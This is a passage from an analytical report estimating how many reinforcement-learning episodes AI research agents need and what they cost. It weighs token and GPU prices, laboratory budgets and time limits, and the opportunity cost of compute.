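The average length of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew roughly linearly from 500 to about 9,000 tokens over about 8,000 updates, so k was about 1. At that rate, 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many updates. Ord agreed that low information efficiency could explain only part of the poor scaling he had found.

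For research agents, a time limit on episodes stops this growth. Once episodes reach the limit, each update takes about the same compute as the last. The growth resumes if the laboratory keeps raising the limit to train on longer projects.

Another commenter questions how well bits measure ability. Ord's reasoning implies that reinforcement learning supplied only a tiny share of the information in OpenAI's o3, yet o3 was far more capable than the company's earlier GPT-4o. A few bits can make a large difference if they select between skills the model already has.

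### Ways to learn from fewer episodes

The most reliable way to reduce the number of episodes needed is to start with a better model. A policy that succeeds 1% of the time needs an average of 100 episodes per success, or 1,200 GPU-hours at 12 GPU-hours per episode. At a 20% success rate, it needs five episodes, or 60 GPU-hours. *Bits per Sample* likewise argues that pretraining raises the success rate to a level where rewards carry useful information. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, a much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Most of the gain that Du and colleagues reported on Kaggle tasks came from fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

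Denser rewards, such as those for Du and colleagues' windows, let a model learn more from the same experiments. *Bits per Sample* also suggests estimating the final reward partway through an episode, which would make it possible to stop hopeless attempts early. This should be easier in machine learning than in mathematics, because the loss can be measured throughout a training run. In Pakhomov and colleagues' optimizer task, the first half hour was enough to rule out eight of the nine candidates. However, an estimate based on early results could favour methods that improve quickly at first.

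Tasks that need little compute can replace some that need much more if the skills transfer. An episode that takes 0.1 GPU-hours only has to teach 1% as much as a 12-hour one to be the better use of compute. Zhou and colleagues found that some skills transfer from tiny datasets to full-size Kaggle tasks. Transfer between more distant subjects is less certain. Ord recalls that when DeepMind trained agents on Atari games, learning one game usually made it harder to learn another. But when Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and code together, it improved steadily on both.

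A mixture may also protect skills the policy already has. Training only on very hard problems made Cheng and colleagues' model much worse at easier ones. Adding problems of moderate difficulty prevented most of this loss and only slightly reduced the gain on the hard ones. A laboratory that trains on 12-hour tasks could include short ones for the same reason, with almost no extra compute.

Reusing episodes saves compute because training on an episode takes far less of it than running a 12-hour experiment. But reuse provides no new outcomes, and the episodes become stale as the model changes. Fine-tuning on the best episodes partly avoids this problem, but in Cai and colleagues' experiments it recovered only part of the gain from reinforcement learning.

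GRPO also doesn't train the policy on the error messages, loss curves and test results that its experiments produce. *Bits per Sample* notes that people learn a great deal from what they observe during a task, whatever the outcome. A laboratory could also train the policy to predict the results of its experiments. A log of 10,000 tokens holds far more information than one reward, although much of it would have little use.

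### One task, a family of tasks or research judgement

The number of episodes also depends on what the policy should learn. The narrowest goal is to improve on one task. With a single problem, no other task can pull the weights in a different direction. Cheng and colleagues give a bound for a simplified version of this case, in which the remaining shortfall after t updates is of the order of

a / (G × t) + b / t

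where a and b are constants. Doubling the group size halves only the first term, while doubling the number of updates halves both, so more updates are the better use of a fixed number of episodes.

Yang and colleagues improved a small model on single Kaggle competitions, apparently using about 12,800 episodes for each competition. Si and colleagues' policy converged on simple ideas after a similar number of episodes. If a laboratory wants only one good result, search may need fewer experiments than training.

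Improving on a family of tasks takes more varied episodes. Zhou and colleagues reported gains on unseen Kaggle tasks after 1,600 or 6,400 episodes, and Cai and colleagues after at least 25,600. That many episodes can produce some improvement, but approaching the ceiling may take far more, since in mathematics it took millions.

Training on many tasks also creates interference, where learning one task makes the policy worse at another. Cheng and colleagues' model initially solved some problems 30% to 60% of the time but almost never solved them by the end of training. Larger groups made progress more even, so training a broader policy requires more episodes per task.

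Existing evidence doesn't support any estimate of how many episodes a policy needs to learn general research judgement. This judgement includes deciding which question to study, when to abandon an approach and whether to believe a surprising result. The effects of these decisions may take months to appear, and they depend heavily on luck. Suppose one policy chooses projects that succeed 50% of the time and another chooses projects that succeed 55% of the time. Reliably detecting that difference takes about 1,600 projects from each, by the usual statistical standards. Training a policy to improve by that much could take many more.

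It is also unclear whether more episodes of the same kind would teach judgement at all. *Bits per Sample* argues that a simple rule of thumb appears in a policy's attempts far more often than a careful general approach, so training strengthens the rule of thumb until it displaces the general approach. Ord expects reinforcement learning to greatly improve the skills it targets but few others. His example is a DeepMind system that could beat anyone at Go but couldn't play tic-tac-toe.

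One LessWrong commenter doubts that this breadth is necessary. If a model learned the specific skill of preparing its own datasets and training tasks, it could adapt itself to each new job. It would then need less general judgement at first, but more episodes for every new kind of research.

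## How many episodes a laboratory can afford

Two estimates from 2025 give the dollar cost of the compute for training a model on one task. Both are for software engineering tasks, where experiments need few or no GPUs. The estimates cover the tokens in an episode, but a laboratory training a model on machine-learning research tasks also has to pay for the GPUs that run the agent's experiments.

### The price of training on one task

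Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assumed that an attempt would soon involve about 500,000 tokens. In their experience, advanced tasks already averaged around 100,000, and transcript lengths were growing fivefold each year. They priced the tokens at $15 per million, the API price for output from the Grok 4 model. With a group size of 64, one task costs

500,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 × 64 = $480

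per training run. If a laboratory uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400.

The group size is questionable. Erdil and colleagues attribute it to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's published settings for R1-Zero list 16 answers per question. With a group size of 16, the cost falls to $120 per run and $600 over five runs. Erdil and colleagues also price the whole transcript as output, although much of an agent's transcript consists of files and command results that the model reads, and companies usually charge less for input.

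Ryan Greenblatt, in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), estimated a cost of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software-engineering task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. The estimate by Erdil and colleagues uses a number of attempts within that range, 320 (five groups of 64), but a higher price of $7.50 per attempt.

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety organization that published Greenblatt's post, thought his estimate was 10 to 100 times too low. The commenter expected a laboratory to want about 100 updates with about 100 attempts each, for a total of about 10,000 attempts. That is plausible for a whole run, but most runs spread their attempts over many tasks. DeepSWE had about 23 episodes per task, Cai and colleagues' run had 191, and Falck and colleagues' had 218. The commenter's figure fits a run on a single problem, such as Si and colleagues'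 pre-training run, which had 8,704 episodes.

### API prices and compute costs

Much of the gap between $7.50 and $1 may arise because Erdil and colleagues used API prices. They wanted the opportunity cost, which is what the laboratory gives up by not using the compute for something else. If it could have sold the same tokens to customers for $7.50, training on them costs $7.50, even if the GPUs cost less. Greenblatt instead estimated what the compute costs the laboratory.

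The gap between the price of tokens and the cost of producing them has grown. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic earned $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and spent $1.02 billion on serving customers. In the first half of 2026, it earned $16.29 billion and spent $2.38 billion. Its revenue per dollar spent on serving therefore rose from $1.14 to $6.84. At the 2026 ratio, tokens that sell for $7.50 would cost about $1.10 to produce, close to the top of Greenblatt's range. At the 2025 ratio, they would cost $6.60, so the choice between price and cost would have made little difference when both estimates appeared.

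These ratios are averages for one company and include subscriptions as well as API sales. The API price is the right measure only if customers would buy the extra tokens. Anthropic reports that demand exceeds its available compute, which supports Erdil and colleagues' approach. But a company that suddenly had far more tokens to sell would probably have to lower its prices, so the average overstates the revenue it gives up.

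### How the forecast turned out

Erdil and colleagues' company, Mechanize, builds training tasks. They used their estimate to argue that laboratories should pay more for such tasks, because a laboratory that spends $2,400 of compute on a $100 task risks wasting the compute. They predicted that within about a year, laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task when training their flagship models.

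Prices had not reached that level by early 2026. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI laboratories and companies that build training tasks, and several agreed that a task typically cost $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, a complex software-engineering task cost $20,000. The forecast still had about half a year to run, so prices may have reached a few thousand dollars by August. Barber and Denain also cite the $2,400 compute estimate, but they take it from Mechanize, so they do not independently confirm it.

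### Adding the GPUs for experiments

The price of a GPU-hour depends on the contract and has risen quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports the on-demand prices of Nebius, a cloud company, from October 1, 2026:

| GPU | Old price per hour | New price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 |
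| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 |

Longer contracts cost less. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* gives $2.35 per hour for a one-year H100 contract in March 2026, up from $1.70 the previous October. Market data in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news report, show H100 rents rising from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. For another data set, Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports a 35% increase in H100 rents since January, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) reports 54%.

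At $4.50 per hour, a 12-hour episode on one H100 costs $54 for the experiments alone. A group of 64 episodes costs $3,456, about seven times the $480 that Erdil and colleagues give for tokens. Over five training runs, the total is $17,280. By their argument, a laboratory should be willing to pay more for a good research task than for a good coding task.

A laboratory also has to find out which tasks are worth using. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed in about 2% to 3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. With 12-hour episodes, 64 attempts at each of 200 tasks would take about 154,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as the 6,400-episode run described earlier. Graded scores reduce the GPU-hours needed, because a few attempts are enough to show whether scores vary. Testing the tasks with a shorter time limit also reduces them.

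### What falling token prices change

The tokens in an episode are becoming cheaper. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 per year. One reason is that newer models use fewer tokens for the same performance. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December.

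For research episodes, this saves little. Suppose an 8-hour episode uses $7.50 of tokens and one H100 at $4.50 per hour:

| | Tokens | Experiments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $7.50 | $36.00 | $43.50 |
| Tokens 5 times cheaper | $1.50 | $36.00 | $37.50 |
| Tokens 10 times cheaper | $0.75 | $36.00 | $36.75 |

The total falls by 14% to 16%. Nebius's price increase in October added $5.20 to the same episode, nearly as much as a fivefold drop in token prices would save. A laboratory that trains its newest model may save less, because Epoch AI's estimate applies to a fixed level of capability and newer agents tend to write longer transcripts.

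Some of the progress on tokens comes from software that generates text more efficiently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6 times, so the same amount of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. More efficient text generation doesn't help an experiment that trains an image classifier, but it might help one that itself generates a lot of text, such as reinforcement learning on a small language model.

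Newer GPUs make experiments cheaper only if the agent's code runs much faster on them. A B200 costs 1.9 times as much per hour as an H100 at Nebius, so it saves money only when it runs the code more than 1.9 times as fast. Small Kaggle scripts that spend much of their time loading data are unlikely to speed up that much.

### Episodes for a given budget

The next table divides three budgets by four episode costs. It treats every GPU as an H100 at $4.50 per hour.

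| Episode | GPU-hours | Cost | 100,000 GPU-hours ($450,000) | 1 million GPU-hours ($4.5 million) | 10 million GPU-hours ($45 million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One short script | 0.15 | $0.68 | 667,000 | 6.7 million | 67 million |
| 20 turns with scripts of a few minutes | 1 | $4.50 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| One GPU for a day | 24 | $108 | 4,200 | 42,000 | 417,000 |
| Eight GPUs for 8 hours | 64 | $288 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 156,000 |

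The number of episodes a laboratory can run depends more on the kind of episode than on the budget. A budget of 100,000 GPU-hours is enough for 667,000 short scripts, but 100 times that budget is enough for only 417,000 day-long episodes.

The table doesn't include compute for failed runs or preliminary experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. At those shares, a budget of 1 million GPU-hours would leave 96,000 to 226,000 for the final run, enough for 4,000 to 9,400 day-long episodes. A single project that follows a published method could probably use a larger share for its final run, because these estimates cover all of a company's research.

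### The budgets next to a laboratory's fleet

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A fleet of that size provides 10 million GPU-hours in under six hours. The smallest of the five fleets covered, SpaceXAI's, would take about 16 hours.

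Epoch AI estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development, but gives no share for reinforcement learning. Suppose a tenth of the research half goes to final training runs, as Denain and Wu found for 2024, and a tenth of that goes to machine-learning research tasks. The second tenth is only an assumption. The result is

1.74 million × 8,760 hours × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 76 million GPU-hours per year

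That would pay for 3.2 million day-long episodes on one GPU, or 1.2 million episodes of 64 GPU-hours.

The real number could be lower because Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, which measure peak computing speed. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts one of Google's TPUv7 chips as about 2.3 H100s, but a script that needs one chip for a day occupies the whole TPUv7, even if it runs no faster than on an H100. On the other hand, OpenAI's fleet roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, so it is probably much larger by now.

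Smaller companies can afford fewer GPU-hours. Denain and Wu report yearly research compute spending of $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai. A run of 10 million GPU-hours would cost 32% of MiniMax's yearly spending and 21% of Z.ai's, while a run of 1 million would cost 2% to 3%.

### When time runs out before money

With synchronous training, 100 updates take at least 33 days if episodes last 8 hours and at least 100 days if they last 24 hours, however many GPUs the laboratory has. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical. A nine-month run with day-long episodes allows about 270 updates, fewer than half of the 659 in Falck and colleagues' run.

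Whether money or time is the limit depends on which allows fewer updates:

updates the money allows = budget / (episodes per update × GPU-hours per episode)

updates the time allows = hours available / hours per episode

The two are equal when

budget = episodes per update × GPUs per episode × hours available

Money limits how many episodes a laboratory can run if it cannot afford to keep one full batch running until the deadline. Above that budget, the limit is time. With 64 episodes per update and 90 days, the threshold is about 138,000 GPU-hours if each episode uses one GPU, and 1.1 million if each uses eight. The length of an episode doesn't change these figures, because a full batch uses the same number of GPUs throughout the 90 days.

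The table shows the number of updates in 90 days, with 64 episodes per update. In the last column, training is asynchronous and episodes are stale by up to eight updates.

| Episode | Budget in GPU-hours | Updates the money allows | Updates the time allows, synchronous | Updates the time allows, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU for 24 hours | 100,000 | 65 | 90 | 800 |
| One GPU for 24 hours | 1 million | 651 | 90 | 800 |
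| One GPU for 24 hours | 10 million | 6,510 | 90 | 800 |
| Eight GPUs for 8 hours | 100,000 | 24 | 270 | 2,420 |
| Eight GPUs for 8 hours | 1 million | 244 | 270 | 2,420 |
| Eight GPUs for 8 hours | 10 million | 2,441 | 270 | 2,420 |

Asynchronous training does not increase the number of updates for a laboratory with 100,000 GPU-hours, because the laboratory runs out of GPU-hours before it runs out of time either way. With 10 million GPU-hours, asynchronous training raises the number of updates from 90 to 800 for day-long episodes and from 270 to 2,420 for episodes on eight GPUs. With 1 million GPU-hours, it raises the number for day-long episodes from 90 to 651, when the GPU-hours run out.

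Those 651 updates may improve the policy less than 651 synchronous ones would. Li and colleagues saw the slowest early progress on mathematics when they allowed a staleness of eight. But Falck and colleagues' policy improved when trained on episodes up to three to six updates old, so moderate staleness seems workable on research tasks.

A laboratory with money left over can also enlarge its batches. With 1 million GPU-hours and 90 synchronous updates, it could run 463 day-long episodes per update instead of 64. The larger batch gives each update better information, but the policy still changes only 90 times. Splitting episodes into windows, as Du and colleagues did, addresses the delay more directly.

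### University groups and large companies

Zhou and colleagues call this kind of training on the original Kaggle tasks infeasible. At Nebius' price, the estimated 7,000 H200-hours for their run on those tasks would cost about $38,000, a small expense for Meta. Time is the more serious obstacle. If each synchronous run took three weeks, the nine reinforcement learning runs behind their main results and their test of sparse rewards would take over six months one after another. Running them in parallel would reduce this to three weeks but require nine times as many GPUs.

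Reinforcement learning on machine-learning research tasks is often infeasible for a university group. A group with eight H100s has about 70,000 GPU-hours per year, enough for 2,900 day-long, single-GPU episodes if the GPUs never sit idle. A batch of 64 would take eight days, so the group could complete about 45 updates in a year. It could rent GPUs instead, but a single training run of 6,400 12-hour episodes would cost about $346,000 at $4.50 per GPU-hour. If each episode took 0.15 GPU-hours, the group's own eight GPUs could run 6,400 episodes in five days.

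The same $346,000 is a tiny part of a frontier laboratory's budget. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it spends $346,000 in about five minutes and $45 million, the cost of 10 million GPU-hours, in about ten hours. Such a company can pay for full-length episodes, but it still has to wait for them to finish, and it has other uses for the GPUs.

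### What else the GPUs could do

The most visible alternative use of the GPUs is serving customers. If an H100-hour that costs $4.50 earned 6.84 times its cost, which is Anthropic's average ratio, it would bring in about $31. A day-long episode would then mean about $740 in lost revenue, compared with $108 in rent, and 10 million GPU-hours would mean about $308 million, compared with $45 million. These figures are probably too high, because the next customer is likely to pay less than the average one and because experiments can run on older GPUs that are less useful for serving large models.

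The opportunity cost may keep rising. Epoch AI expects a shortage of compute if current trends continue, particularly for agents that work with long histories. Even so, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic evidently expects research to be worth the revenue it gives up.

Training episodes use research compute that could otherwise go to real experiments or to the agents that researchers already use. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently been doubling about every month. An experiment on a training task is valuable because it makes later research more efficient. The laboratory usually learns nothing new from the result, because someone has already solved the task.

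An agent that makes research more efficient is worth more to a laboratory that does more research. Suppose a training run of 10 million GPU-hours produces an agent that saves 1% of the compute in all later research. If OpenAI used half of its end-of-2025 fleet for research, it would save about 76 million GPU-hours per year and recover the compute spent on the run in about seven weeks. MiniMax, which spends $141 million per year on research compute, would save $1.4 million per year and need about 32 years to recover the run's cost of $45 million. Even if a run of 1 million GPU-hours had the same effect, MiniMax would need more than three years to recover its cost, and the agent would be long out of date by then.
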